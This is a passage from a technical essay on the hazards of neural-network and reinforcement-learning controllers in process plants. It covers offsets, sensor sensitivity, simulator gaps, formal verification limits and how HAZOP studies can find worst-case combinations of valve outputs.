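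Designers can easily leave the accumulated error out of a learned controller's inputs. In *Multi-Mode Process Control Using Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a network learned to control a simulated stirred reactor from data generated by a proportional-integral (PI) controller. The network's inputs included the present temperature error but not the accumulated error, and the paper describes the PI controller's behaviour as notably hard to reproduce.

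Offsets have also appeared on real equipment, though not in chemical plants. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks* (2026), a controller for plasma rotation in a fusion device tracked its targets well in simulation. On the real device, the rotation followed the targets but with steady errors. *Control of a Twin Rotor using Twin Delayed Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient* (2025) reports a similar offset on a laboratory rig and attributes it to an idealised simulator.

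Model-based controllers have the same problem. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026) warns that model errors and slow drift can leave an offset, and adds integral correction to both the learned controller and a conventional one. *Offset-Free Data-Driven Predictive Control* (2026) studies controllers that predict directly from recorded data, without a neural network. In its simulations, the standard version left an offset, and one of the two corrections tested worked only when the process had no integrating behaviour. That correction would not suit a separator's level loop, because the level is integrating: it keeps rising as long as more liquid enters than leaves.

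The variable that the integral term acts on also matters. *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines a PI loop with a learned function of temperatures, f, on a simulated reactor. The loop drives the difference between the valve opening and f to zero, so if f is wrong, the loop can reach its target exactly while the concentration is off. To judge a learned controller's integral action, one therefore needs to know which error it integrates.

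### Fouling and feed changes

A controller that fits the plant on the first day can develop an offset as the plant changes. A cooling jacket removes heat at the rate

Q = UA · (T − T_c)

where UA measures how well heat passes through the wall, T is the reactor temperature and T_c the jacket temperature. Suppose the clean jacket holds the reactor at 350 K with T_c at 330 K. If deposits reduce UA by 20%, the temperature difference has to grow by 25%, from 20 to 25 K, so T_c has to fall to 325 K. A network that has trained only on the clean jacket, and has no integral action, will not lower T_c far enough, and the reactor will run warm.

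A PID loop would compensate for the fouling by lowering T_c to 325 K, and no one would notice. It would keep compensating until the cooling valve was fully open, then lose control of the temperature. The fouling therefore shows up earlier with the learned controller, as a small error.

Bloor and colleagues kept UA constant in their simulation but tested an unmeasured change in the feed. They trained the controllers with feed concentrations of 1.5, 1.6 and 1.9 mol/m³ and tested them at 1.75. The hybrid scored −1.38 and the plain network −1.76. The network tracked its set point poorly both before and after the change. Bloor and colleagues describe its behaviour as a compromise, which makes sense because it could not measure the feed and had to find outputs that worked tolerably across the training concentrations. They also say the test conditions were outside the network's training, although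 1.75 lies between the values it trained on. The feed changed in one step, so the test doesn't show how a controller degrades over months.

Retraining on recent plant data may not solve the problem, because the data may not be good enough. *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (2026) analyses what happens when a fixed network takes over from whatever controlled the process before. The process then reaches different states from those in the training data. If the network controls well, the process also varies little, so the new data contain little information about how it would respond to a larger change. Engineers who fit conventional models have the same difficulty, so they run plant tests in which they move the valves on purpose.

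### Small sensor errors

A PID loop's constants fix how strongly it responds to an error in its reading, while a network's sensitivity to such errors varies with the situation. Small errors in many of the network's readings can also add up.

Suppose a network reads 900 sensors, and an error of 1 point in any of them moves one valve by 0.1 points. If every sensor is off by 1 point in a random, independent direction, the errors mostly cancel, and the valve typically moves by 0.1 × √900 = 3 points. If the errors all push the valve the same way, it moves by 0.1 × 900 = 90 points, which is most of its travel. Tests with random noise can therefore give much more reassuring results than a search for the worst combination of errors. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, carry out such searches for robot controllers and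 call sensitivity to perturbations an obstacle to using these controllers in practice.

Learned controllers have handled random noise fairly well. Agyei and colleagues applied a disturbance to the reactor and then added noise, and all five controllers stayed stable. TD3 recovered from the disturbance in about 3.5 seconds, compared with 6 for LQI, though the output varied more under TD-MPC2 once the noise began.

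Their second benchmark, two masses joined by a spring, gives figures for how much each controller moved its output in total.

| Controller | Ideal conditions | With disturbance and noise | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| LQI (conventional) | 45.9 | 106.2 | 2.3 times |
| DDPG | 21.3 | 109.1 | 5.1 times |
| TD3 | 10.9 | 43.3 | 4.0 times |
| PPO | 22.4 | 80.7 | 3.6 times |
| TD-MPC2 | 19.2 | 86.5 | 4.5 times |

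The learned controllers' output movement increased by larger factors, but it started much lower. Valve wear depends on total movement, and even with noise, three of the four moved their outputs less than LQI did. Agyei and colleagues applied the disturbance and the noise in the same test, so the table does not show how much of the increase came from noise.

*State-Space Model-Enabled Reinforcement Learning for Magnetic Configuration Control on EXL-50U* (2026) reports another simulation that supports the same conclusion. A learned controller for a fusion device received position readings with random errors of about 2 cm and a delay of 2 milliseconds. It kept everything within safe limits, though the vertical position oscillated moderately.

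### Switching between limits

A very sensitive controller with hard limits will often be at one limit or the other. If a valve signal is clamped between 20% and 70%, and the controller moves the valve by 20 points for each point of level, a 2.5-point change in the reading takes the valve from one limit to the other. Ordinary measurement noise could then make the valve switch at almost every step. A PID loop with a gain of 20 would do much the same, and an on-off thermostat is designed to switch between two states.

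The reward function can allow this behaviour. Bloor and colleagues penalise the size of each output but not the change from one output to the next, so the sequence 20, 70, 20, 70 receives the same penalty as 20, 20, 70, 70. The predictive controllers described earlier do penalise each move, through the constant λ.

However, the reactor tests contain no clear case of switching. On Agyei and colleagues' reactor, TD-MPC2 was the most active controller. Its output peaked at 2.64 and moved by 3.50 in total, which is less than one swing from zero to the peak and back. The learned function in *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* gave smoother control than the method it replaced, although its reward did not penalize movement either. Switching therefore has a credible mechanism but weaker experimental support than the offset or the errors outside the training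 data. It is also the easiest to prevent, because a rate limit in the BPCS stops the valve from following a signal that jumps back and forth.

### Gaps between simulator and plant

Reinforcement learning searches for outputs that score well in the simulator, and some of them may score well only because the simulator is wrong. If a column simulator leaves out flooding, for example, running the column close to flooding looks harmless.

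Searching a simulator for the best way to run a unit makes the simulator's errors matter more, because the search favours options that the simulator overrates. If 100 options are equally good and the simulator's estimate of each has a random error of about 1%, the one that looks best will appear about 2.5% better than it is. A conventional optimiser with an inaccurate model has the same problem.

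Hardware tests confirm that a learned controller's performance drops when it moves from the simulator to the machine. *Contraction Metric Based Safe Reinforcement Learning Force Control for a Hydraulic Actuator* (2026) compares a controller trained on the real actuator with one trained only in simulation. The actuator had to follow a force that rose and fell by 300 newtons at 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 cycles a second. The controller trained on the real actuator was more accurate at all but the lowest frequency, where the two were about equal.

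*Data-driven control of hydraulic impact hammers under strict operational and control constraints* (2026) comes closer to showing the mechanism. Its controllers moved a hammer to target positions in 100 trials in a simulator and 100 on the real machine. They met tight accuracy limits less often on the real machine. The paper suggests that the learned model of the machine gave misleading predictions in some regions, and that training then produced poor control there. But neither study shows that training steered controllers toward states where the simulator was wrong. A researcher could test this by checking whether the simulator is less accurate in the states a trained controller steers toward than in states chosen at random.

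The best numbers for chemical processes are the gain margins that Agyei and colleagues calculated for their reactor. A gain margin is how much more strongly a process could respond than expected before the control loop became unstable. They define it in decibels and report 40 for LQI and between 1.83 and 2.51 for the learned controllers. The process could therefore respond 100 times as strongly as expected before the loop became unstable under LQI, but only 1.23 to 1.34 times as strongly under the learned controllers. It is not unusual for a simulator to underestimate a valve's effect by a quarter, so the learned controllers' margins are thin.

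Gain margins come from linear theory, so for a neural network they describe only small movements around one operating point. The learned controllers were also faster than LQI, and tuning a PID loop for speed also reduces its margin. The result is a good reason to measure a learned controller's margin, but it doesn't prove that all learned controllers are fragile.

### What a worksheet row would capture

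The table compares the six patterns with the usual worksheet entries for a single valve and with conventional controllers that behave the same way.

| Pattern | Nearest usual entry | What the entry leaves out | Conventional equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong output outside the training data | High or low | The conditions that bring it on | PID loop outside its tuned range |
| Lasting offset | High or low, if the offset is large | A small error that never goes away | Proportional-only loop; predictive controller without offset correction |
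| Gradual loss of fit | High or low, eventually | The months of slow change beforehand | Predictive controller with an old model |
| Large response to small sensor errors | High or low if the error lasts; none if it varies | How small the original error was | Loop with too high a gain |
| Switching between limits | None | The repeated movement | On-off control; loop with too high a gain |
| Output that suits only the simulator | High or low | Training favours the wrong output | Optimiser with an inaccurate model |

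"Frozen" describes none of the six, although a crashed program or broken link will freeze a learned controller's outputs as it would any other controller's.

Where "high" or "low" applies, the row for a fully open or fully closed valve usually covers the consequence for that valve, but the row's frequency may be far too low, as it might have been for Kletz's reactor. A network that mishandles one type of crude oil will mishandle it every time a cargo of it arrives. If six cargoes arrive a year, an analyst who assumes one control failure in ten years has underestimated the frequency by a factor of 60.

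### What formal verification can prove

Tests can show that a controller goes wrong, but they cannot cover every situation. Formal verification tries to cover them all by computing a set that contains every state the process could reach. Kafash and colleagues computed such a set for any inputs within limits, but with a learned controller the inputs to the process come from one particular network.

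ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition between verification tools, gives a good picture of what such tools can do. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools performed on 12 benchmarks, including cruise control, pendulums, a quadrotor drone and a docking spacecraft. None is a chemical process. The networks have at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers, and the controllers have at most 12 inputs and six outputs that act on the plant. By comparison, the AI system at Kawasaki adjusts 13 valves and draws on 930 sensors.

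The benchmark whose controller has six outputs is a simple model of an aeroplane. Three tools showed that this controller breaks the safety requirement, and one of them found a violation within 0.7 seconds of simulated flight. The competition therefore has no proof of safety for a controller with six outputs.

The quadrotor has 12 state variables and a controller with three outputs. One tool, CORA, took 33 seconds of computing time to prove that the quadrotor reaches its target height and stays there over a five-second period. CROWN-Reach took 58 minutes for the same proof. JuliaReach completed it only for a range of starting conditions one hundredth as wide. No tool solved the full docking benchmark, which covers 40 seconds.

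Such periods are short for process plants, where a level can take 20 minutes to reach a trip and fouling takes months. A distillation column also has many more state variables than a drone, since even a basic model needs one composition for each tray.

The tools have improved mostly in speed over the past year. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) used the same 12 benchmarks, and the four tools that returned in 2026 proved and disproved essentially the same things. How a network is trained may make more difference. For a robot that has to avoid an obstacle, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a controller with standard training and 2.3 seconds to verify one whose training allowed for uncertain readings.

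The main assumption behind these proofs is that the plant's equations are known. In most of the benchmarks, only the starting state is uncertain, and the network receives the true state, with no sensor noise. Such a proof would not cover fouling, an unmeasured feed change or a stuck transmitter.

Whether a learned controller meets its requirement can also depend on how often it updates its output. On the single-pendulum benchmark, three tools proved that the controller meets its requirement when it updates every 0.05 seconds. The fourth tool, immrax, modeled continuous updates and found that the same network fails. If engineers moved a learned controller from a separate computer into the plant's control system, the update interval might change, and they would then have to repeat the proof.

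Other methods relax some of these limits. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) presents a way to obtain proofs of safety over unlimited time. The method starts with a rule for which outputs are safe in each state, and a proof that any controller that follows the rule is safe forever. It then checks the network alone for outputs that break the rule.

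The separator shows how this could work, although their own examples are vehicles and aircraft. Suppose the vessel has a cross-section of 4 square metres, the controller acts once a minute, the inflow could stop at any time and the level must never fall below 0.5 metres. A safe rule is

outflow ≤ 4 · (level − 0.5)

with the outflow in cubic metres a minute. At a level of 1.5 metres the rule allows 4, and at 0.75 metres it allows 1. A minute at the permitted flow never takes the level below 0.5 metres, and closing the valve is always allowed, so the rule is safe for any length of time. A verification tool would then look for any combination of readings that makes the network exceed it. The proof still relies on a correct level reading and on a valve that passes no more liquid than the model predicts.

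Zenati and Aouf (2026), in *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Using the Keep-Close Approach*, deal with uncertainty about the plant itself. They calculate how far a process controlled by a neural network could stray from a trusted reference model, allowing for delays and effects missing from the equations. They demonstrate the method on simulations of a robot arm and a lander. Using it on a chemical unit would first require a trusted model and a limit on that model's errors.

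*Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) includes the stability check in the training. When a solver finds a state in which the controller fails the check, the method adds that state to the training data and repeats the training. The solver has most difficulty at the edge of a small region around the equilibrium. This is a drawback for continuous plants, which spend most of their time near their set points.

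### Reports from working plants

No public collection of faults in learned process controllers seems to exist. The incidents that HSE analysed date from 1995 or earlier, and the French ministry's review ends in 2012, ten years before the controller at Yokkaichi first ran the column directly. Companies that use learned controllers publish steam savings and days in service, but not how often an interlock acted, operators took over or the plant moved outside the training data. The phone calls from operators at Yokkaichi who wanted to switch the AI off are about the most detailed information available, and they were not reports of a fault.

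A good service record would be some evidence, but it takes a long time to build up. If serious faults occur at random at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in a time T is e^(−λT). Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on the rate:

λ = 3/T

A fault-free record in the 35-day test at Yokkaichi would only show that the fault rate is below about 31 a year. The Kawasaki crude unit has been under AI control for nearly three years, so even a perfect record there would only show that serious faults happen less than about once a year. A LOPA might assume that a control loop fails once in ten years. To support that figure, a plant would need to run one controller for 30 years without a fault, or 30 similar controllers for one year. Retraining changes how the controller moves the valves, so strictly speaking the count starts again each time.

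## Where the worst case lies when one controller moves many valves

No plant will wait 30 years for a fault-free record before relying on a learned controller, so it remains attractive to assume that the controller can produce any output. A team that makes this assumption has to find the worst combination of outputs that the actuators allow. For a single valve, the team usually checks fully open and fully shut. For several valves, checking one at a time can miss the worst combination, even if every valve moves to one position and stays there.

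### Counting the combinations

The one-at-a-time check sends each of a controller's m outputs to its upper and lower limits in turn, which gives 2m cases. If all the outputs can go to their limits together, there are 2ᵐ combinations. These are the corners of the allowed range, which is a rectangle with four corners for two outputs and a box with eight for three.

| Controller | Outputs | One-at-a-time cases | Corners |
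|---|---|---|---|
| Yokkaichi distillation column | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Any controller with eight outputs | 8 | 16 | 256 |
| Kawasaki butadiene extraction unit | 9 | 18 | 512 |
| Kawasaki crude unit | 13 | 26 | 8,192 |

Preferred Networks reports that the AI adjusted nine valves at once during tests on the butadiene extraction unit while monitoring 13 key operating factors. The Yokkaichi column has four one-at-a-time cases, in which one valve is at a limit and the other behaves normally, and four corner cases, in which both valves are at a limit.

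A HAZOP team that spent five minutes on each corner of the crude unit would need 683 hours, or about 17 working weeks. But only a few corners matter for any one hazard, and in the simplest kind of process a team can find them from the cases it has already studied.

### Adding up the effects

Suppose a process is linear, so that each valve's effect on the temperature is proportional to how far the valve moves and does not depend on the other valves. Once the process has settled, the change in temperature is

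ΔT = g₁·Δu₁ + g₂·Δu₂ + … + gₘ·Δuₘ

Here Δu₁ is how far the first valve has moved from its normal position, and g₁ is the temperature change for each unit of that movement. If the first valve can move by up to r₁ in either direction, the most it can add to the temperature is |g₁|·r₁. Since no term depends on any other valve, all the terms can reach their maximum together:

largest rise with all valves = |g₁|·r₁ + |g₂|·r₂ + … + |gₘ|·rₘ

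largest rise in the one-at-a-time check = the largest single term in that sum

For example, a reactor might normally run 40 K below the temperature at which its contents decompose. Opening the heating valve fully adds 30 K, and shutting the coolant valve adds 25 K. The reactor can withstand either fault alone, but together they add 55 K, which takes it 15 K above the decomposition temperature.

The gap can grow with the number of valves. If each of 13 valves could add 5 K, a team might reasonably mark all 13 rows as minor, although the total of 65 K would destroy the same reactor. In a linear process, the team can avoid this mistake by adding up the effects it has already estimated instead of taking the largest, without studying all 8,192 corners. This requires numbers, but many worksheets contain only phrases such as "not significant".

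The one-at-a-time check misses more for some process variables than for others. Downs's *Linking Control Strategy Design and Model Predictive Control* gives illustrative effects for a distillation column with three adjustable flows: heat input, feed and reflux (liquid returned to the top of the column). The last two columns of the table apply the formulas above to his numbers, assuming each flow can move by one unit in either direction.

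| Process variable | Heat input | Feed | Reflux | Largest single effect | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composition of bottom product | −2 | 0.3 | 1 | 2 | 3.3 |
| Temperature near the top | 1 | 0.1 | −0.8 | 1 | 1.9 |
| Flow of top product | 2 | 0 | −1 | 2 | 3 |
| Pressure drop across the column | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 |

The one-at-a-time check is nearly right for the pressure drop, which depends mostly on heat input, but it finds only about half of the largest temperature change. No single combination is the worst for the whole column, because high heat with low reflux raises the temperature most, while high heat with high reflux raises the pressure drop most.

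The same arithmetic applies when the danger is too little flow. If too little gas passes through a centrifugal compressor, it surges, meaning that the flow repeatedly reverses, which can damage the machine. A plant can prevent this by sending some of the outlet gas back to the inlet through a recycle valve. Suppose 70 units of gas an hour go downstream, 30 go through the recycle valve, and the compressor surges below 60. If the controller closes only the discharge valve, as far as its clamp allows, 40 units still go downstream and 70 pass through the compressor. If it shuts only the recycle valve, 70 units still pass through. If it does both, only 40 pass through and the compressor surges. Plants usually have a separate anti-surge controller that opens the recycle valve in time, so this combination is a concern mainly where the learned controller has taken over that valve.

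Conventional multivariable controllers can also push several outputs to their limits together. Downs, who worked on such controllers at Eastman Chemical, explains that a controller using linear programming to choose its operating point ends up at a corner of the permitted region. Some sides of that region are limits on process variables and others are limits on the outputs, so several outputs may be at their limits in normal operation. He also warns that engineers can add constraints so easily that a complete analysis of the controller becomes practically impossible. Eastman's engineers spent considerable time investigating undesirable outcomes and found that the controller had done exactly what they had programmed it to do. HAZOP teams therefore had reason to examine combinations of outputs before anyone used a neural network.

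### Why the worst case is often at a corner

Few processes are linear over the full travel of their valves, but the worst case is still at a corner under weaker conditions. Suppose the proposed worst combination has the first valve half open. If, with the other valves fixed, the consequence is monotone in that valve, meaning that it only gets worse or only gets better as the valve opens, then the consequence is at least as bad at one of the valve's limits.

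The same is true if the consequence is convex in that valve. A convex curve never rises above the straight line joining its endpoints, so its highest point is at an end. Repeating the step for each valve leads to a corner that is at least as bad as the proposed combination. The argument works as long as each valve meets one of the two conditions at every setting of the other valves.

The argument shows that the worst case is at a corner, but not which one. If opening each valve either always increases the hazard or always reduces it, the one-at-a-time check shows the harmful direction for each valve. The team then needs one more calculation, with every valve at its harmful limit. But the harmful direction sometimes depends on the other valves. For example, cold feed cools a reactor while the catalyst valve is shut, but may heat it once the catalyst is flowing. In that case the team may have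 to check many corners.

Adding up the separate effects can also understate the result, even at the correct corner. The amount of reactant entering a vessel is its flow times its concentration. If one output can raise the flow by 50% and another can raise the concentration by 50%, the effects add up to 100%, but the actual increase is 125%, because 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. A cooling system that can handle twice the normal heat would pass both one-at-a-time cases and the sum, but still be too small. It is safer to recalculate the process at the corner.

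Engineers who design plants for uncertain conditions have studied this problem since the 1980s. *Optimal Process Design Under Uncertainty* (1987) proves that if the plant's constraints are convex, a designer needs to check only the corners, and proposes an algorithm that uses only a small subset of them. But Achenie, Ostrovski and colleagues point out that convexity is hard to verify for practical problems. The methods in *Identification of critical points for the design and synthesis of flexible processes* can find critical points that are not at corners.

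These works mostly treat conditions such as feed quality as uncertain and let the controls adjust to them. The any-output assumption makes the controls uncertain too, so a team can use the same mathematics but can't count on the controller to correct anything.

### Worst cases inside the range

A setting between two safe limits can be unsafe. For example, a pipe might carry 10 units of methane, to which a controller can add between 0 and 1,000 units of air. Methane burns in air only when it makes up roughly 5% to 15% of the mixture.

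| Air added | Methane in the mixture | Flammable? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | No, too little air |
| 57 | 15% | At the upper limit |
| 100 | 9% | Yes |
| 190 | 5% | At the lower limit |
| 1,000 | 1% | No, too little methane |

The methane concentration falls steadily as the air increases, but the hazard is not monotone because the danger lies in a band between the extremes. The band covers about 13% of the air valve's range, and a check at quarter steps would miss it. At 250 units of air, the mixture is already past the band, at 3.8% methane.

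Any chemical engineer would ask about flammability here, and the guidewords "More" and "Less" let a team consider intermediate flows. The cause column limits the team to extremes, because it lists "air valve fails open" and "air valve fails shut", which both lead to a mixture that can't burn. A learned controller that chose 100 units of air would be well within its limits and would appear to be operating normally.

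Chemical reactions can behave similarly. Soroush, Samandari Masooleh and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Predictive Safety Optimal Actions to Detect and Handle Process Operation Hazards*, model a stirred reactor in which a substance A turns into B, and B turns into C. The concentration of B must stay at or below 3.5 kmol/m³ and that of A at or below 2. Solving their equations for steady flow gives these concentrations:

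| Flow through the reactor (m³ an hour) | A (kmol/m³) | B (kmol/m³) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 (normal) | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| 20 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

With no flow, the reactor eventually uses up both A and B, while with a very high flow, much of A leaves before it can react. B therefore peaks in between, at about 5 m³ an hour. If the valve could pass 20 m³ an hour, B would be within its limit with the valve closed or fully open, but well above it at flows around the peak.

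In the model, however, the valve passes at most 2 m³ an hour, and B keeps rising up to that flow. With a larger valve, a team that checked A as well as B would notice a problem at the upper end, where A is far above its limit. So a peak in the middle of the range is chemically realistic, but whether a check at the ends would miss it depends on the valve's size and what else the team checks. The reactor that Bloor and colleagues used to test neural controllers has a similar peak.

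### One row for each hazard

Defenders of the any-output assumption can fairly reply that such peaks are exceptions. More heat makes a vessel hotter, and more inflow or less outflow raises its level. An engineer can often see the direction of each effect from a heat or mass balance, without proving anything about convexity. In these cases the worst combination has every valve at its harmful limit, so the engineer needn't check the middle of the range.

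This reply is convincing for most temperature, level and pressure hazards, but it supports checking a corner rather than one valve at a time. The team could do this by adding one worksheet row for each hazard, with the cause "controller sets every output in the harmful direction". A unit with six serious hazards would need six extra rows, not 8,192. The row for the heated reactor would show a rise of 55 K and an obvious need for another safeguard. Before deciding how much to spend, the team also needs to determine how often a controller would produce such a combination.

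Reactive chemistry needs more care because moving a valve in a direction that worsens one hazard can reduce another. Soroush and colleagues calculated the best emergency action for a reactor that turns a monomer into a polymer. An initiator starts the reaction, and an inhibitor, which slows it, may contaminate the monomer feed. The table shows the best settings for four flows under worst-case conditions.

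| To keep this below its limit | Cooling water | Steam | Monomer feed | Initiator feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor temperature | Maximum | Off | Off | Off |
| Monomer concentration | Maximum | Off | Off | Maximum |
| Initiator concentration | Maximum | Off | Maximum | Off |
| Inhibitor concentration | Maximum | Off | Off | Maximum |

If each valve's effect always has the same direction, the most harmful combination of valve movements is the opposite of the most helpful one. The harmful direction can differ between hazards. Stopping the initiator, for example, helps keep the temperature down but lets unreacted monomer build up. A team that wrote a single row for "all outputs in the harmful direction" would therefore have to specify the hazard.

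### Trips and relief valves

A second reply is that safeguards respond to process conditions. A high-temperature trip on the heated reactor acts when the temperature reaches the trip setting, whichever valves caused the rise. Its designer therefore doesn't need a list of valve combinations, which is an advantage over any check that depends on one.

The designer still needs to know how fast the temperature can rise. Suppose the trip acts at 35 K above normal, and the temperature approaches its final value exponentially with a time constant of 30 minutes:

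rise after t minutes = final rise × (1 − e^(−t/30))

With the heating valve fully open and the coolant normal, the final rise is 30 K, so the trip never acts. With the coolant valve shut as well, the final rise is 55 K. The temperature reaches the trip setting after 30 minutes and the dangerous 40 K rise after 39 minutes, so the trip has about nine minutes to stop the heating and restore the cooling. That may be plenty of time, but a team that studied one valve at a time would have no reason to check, because neither fault alone raises the temperature to the trip setting.

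Relief valve sizing depends more directly on the list of scenarios. EPA's *What does "relief system design basis" mean?* explains that the design basis describes the overpressure scenarios the designer considered and identifies the one with the largest load. Typical scenarios include fire, cooling water failure and control valve failure. If fire requires the largest relief valve, that valve may also be large enough for several wrong controller outputs at once, but someone has to calculate the load from those outputs to find out.

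A trip can also depend on a variable that responds too late. In *Model-Predictive Safety System for Predictive Detection of Operation Hazards*, Soroush, Mohseni Ahooyi and colleagues simulated an industrial-scale polymer reactor with inhibitor in its monomer feed. The inhibitor held back the reaction at first, so unreacted monomer built up. A conventional safety system acted when the temperature reached 375 K, after 34 minutes, but it could not keep the temperature below that limit even with maximum cooling and no further feed. A model-based system predicted the hazard after about 3.5 minutes and stopped the feeds in time.

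The comparison somewhat disadvantages the conventional system, which acted only at the limit and so had no margin. The predictive system also had a perfect model and measurements of every variable. Still, a large buildup of unreacted monomer is dangerous before the temperature shows it, and a controller could cause one by setting the monomer and initiator flows badly.

### Searching the range with a model

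The predictive system in that simulation uses model-predictive safety, which Soroush and colleagues propose adding above a plant's conventional safety systems. At each moment, the system uses the model to check whether any available safety action could keep the process within its limits over a coming period, such as the next 12 minutes. It raises one alarm if no action would work under normal conditions, and another if none would work under the worst conditions in a given range.

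To prepare for this, engineers calculate the best action for each limit in advance. Let ψ be the amount by which a variable exceeds its limit, u the safety action, d the uncertain conditions and t the time. The calculation is

min over u of [ max over d and t of ψ ]

The any-output assumption requires a different calculation:

max over u, d and t of ψ

The first calculation shows whether *some* action can protect the plant, while the second shows whether *every* output is safe. The heated reactor could pass the first and fail the second, because shutting the heating valve and opening the coolant valve would protect it, but opening the heating valve and shutting the coolant valve would destroy it. A good result from model-predictive safety therefore doesn't establish that every output is safe. But engineers could use the same model for both calculations, and the second should be simpler because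 all its inputs are set to produce the worst result.

Soroush and colleagues search using particle swarm optimisation. This method tries many settings at once, then moves each one partly towards its own best so far and partly towards the best that any of the others has found. For each candidate safety action, a second swarm searches for the worst conditions.

Each calculation took a few seconds for the A-to-B-to-C reactor and about 20 minutes on 12 processors for the polymer reactor, which had 17 variables to search. Because this work happens in advance, the system needs at most two simulations per limit when it runs on the plant.

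Trying every combination soon becomes impractical. If one simulation of the crude unit took a minute, a single computer could test all 8,192 corners in under six days. Adding a half-open position for each valve would raise the number to 3¹³, or about 1.6 million, which would take three years. Testing five positions for each valve would take more than 2,000 years. The engineer would also have to repeat the work for each type of crude oil and each feed rate that might change the answer.

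Faster approximations can reduce the computation needed. Tian, Jagana and colleagues (2023), in *Feasibility/Flexibility-based optimization for process design and operations*, review methods that run the full simulator at a limited number of settings, fit a simple model to the results, then choose new settings near the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable operation. They illustrate the approach with a tablet-making line that has six operating variables. In a safety study, the fitted model's errors matter most near that boundary, so it makes sense to concentrate the simulator runs there.

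Soroush and colleagues acknowledge that no general technique is certain to find the true optimum of such problems, so a search of this kind that finds no dangerous combination does not prove that none exists. It may have missed one, particularly if the dangerous settings form a narrow band like the one in the methane example. If a search does find a dangerous combination, an engineer can confirm it with a single simulation.

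The search also assumes that the model is right. Engineers check their models mostly against data from normal operation, but the worst combinations push the process far from it. In *Dynamic Risk-based Process Design and Operational Optimization via Multi-Parametric Programming*, Ali, Cai and colleagues (2024) call it an open question how to set the bounds on disturbances and model errors within which safe control is guaranteed. Soroush and colleagues also hold safety actions and uncertain conditions constant throughout the prediction. *A Functional Safety System That Prescribes Optimal Time-Varying Proactive Actions* extends the method to actions and conditions that change over time.

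When a search does find a dangerous combination, it can also help engineers set the clamps. Tian and colleagues describe a measure called the flexibility index: the largest factor by which a designer can scale all the uncertain ranges around the normal point without breaking any limit. For the heated reactor, with the two valve positions as the uncertain quantities, the factor δ satisfies

δ · (30 + 25) = 40, so δ = 0.73

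If the BPCS lets the heating valve move no more than 73% of the way from its normal position to fully open, and the coolant valve no more than 73% of the way to fully shut, no combination of the two can exceed the 40 K margin. In practice an engineer would choose tighter limits to leave room for error. The coolant valve could still open fully, because opening it does no harm here, but the limit on the heating valve might slow start-up.

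## Oscillation, instability and action in the wrong direction

In the heated reactor, both valves move once and stay put, and the temperature settles 55 K above normal. "High", "low" and "frozen" describe signals that end up constant, as these do. None of them describes a valve that keeps oscillating or a controller that makes every error larger by moving its valve the wrong way. Both faults are old and appear in the repair tickets that Anyakora reviewed.

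### How a worksheet could record movement

HAZOP teams already have guidewords for oscillation and for action in the wrong direction. If the design intent is a steady flow, "Other than" gives "flow other than steady", which covers oscillation. If the design intent for a controller is "the outlet valve opens as the level rises", "Reverse" gives "the outlet valve closes as the level rises".

Printed worksheets tend to reserve "Reverse" for flow. Intel's *Hazard and Operability Study* (2001), a blank form, lists it under flow and has only "High" and "Low" for pressure, level and temperature. The form has no line for oscillation, though a team could add one. Primatech warns against using "Reverse" loosely. It says a team should record a check valve installed backwards as a cause of "no flow". By the same reasoning, a reversed level controller belongs in the cause column under "high level" and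 "low level", unless the team has chosen the control signal as one of its variables.

Nobody seems to have counted how often HAZOP worksheets include oscillation or action in the wrong direction. The spillway study has a row for gates that move erratically, but Feltoe's debutaniser worksheet has no row for either fault. Evans, Gazeaud and Gill (2015), in *MORE FLOW!! What HAZOPs need to know about Flow Assurance*, find it puzzling that HAZOP studies do not always recognise fluctuating flow, because it is very common even in normal operation.

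Evans and his co-authors, who work for the consultancy g3baxi, came to the subject through a HAZOP of a plant whose throughput was due to rise by 10%. They had assumed a steady flow and planned to check the equipment at 10% above it. The actual flow varied by 15% either way in less than an hour. If the swings grew in proportion to the average, the new peak would be 1.10 × 1.15 = 1.265 times the old average, well above the 1.10 they had planned to check. They now suggest that teams ask for the highest and lowest transient flows, whether tuning or slow instruments cause upsets, and whether operators have had to switch any control loops to manual.

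The omission has a practical reason. Andow, Lees and Murphy, in *The Propagation of Faults in Process Plants*, explain that HAZOP, fault trees and similar methods reduce continuous behaviour to a few states. Flow becomes high, normal or low, and the stickiness of a valve becomes "jammed open", "normal movement" or "jammed shut". A full dynamic model would be more complete, but it takes a great deal of work to build, and an engineer could try an unlimited number of fault conditions in it. The simplification leaves no separate state for a valve that sticks for a while and then jumps.

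### How loops start to oscillate

A sticking valve is one of the leading causes of oscillation, according to Power Magazine. Engineers call the fault stiction, short for static friction, and it can occur while the sensor and controller work properly and the valve still moves. Suppose the flow is slightly too low and the valve sticks. The controller's integral term keeps growing until the signal overcomes the friction, and the valve jumps too far. Now the flow is too high, so the integral term shrinks, and the valve sticks again before jumping back.

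Engineers can often identify the cause of an oscillation from the shape of its trend. The International Society of Automation's *closed loop control troubleshooting* explains that poor tuning usually produces smooth sine waves, while a faulty valve makes the controller output look more triangular and the measurement squarer. AIChE's *Empirical Process Control* describes how an oversized valve can also cycle, because each opening passes more fluid than the process needs and the controller closes it again. One oscillating loop can disturb others. In Power Magazine's example, putting the reheat temperature controller into manual stops the oscillations in all the affected loops.

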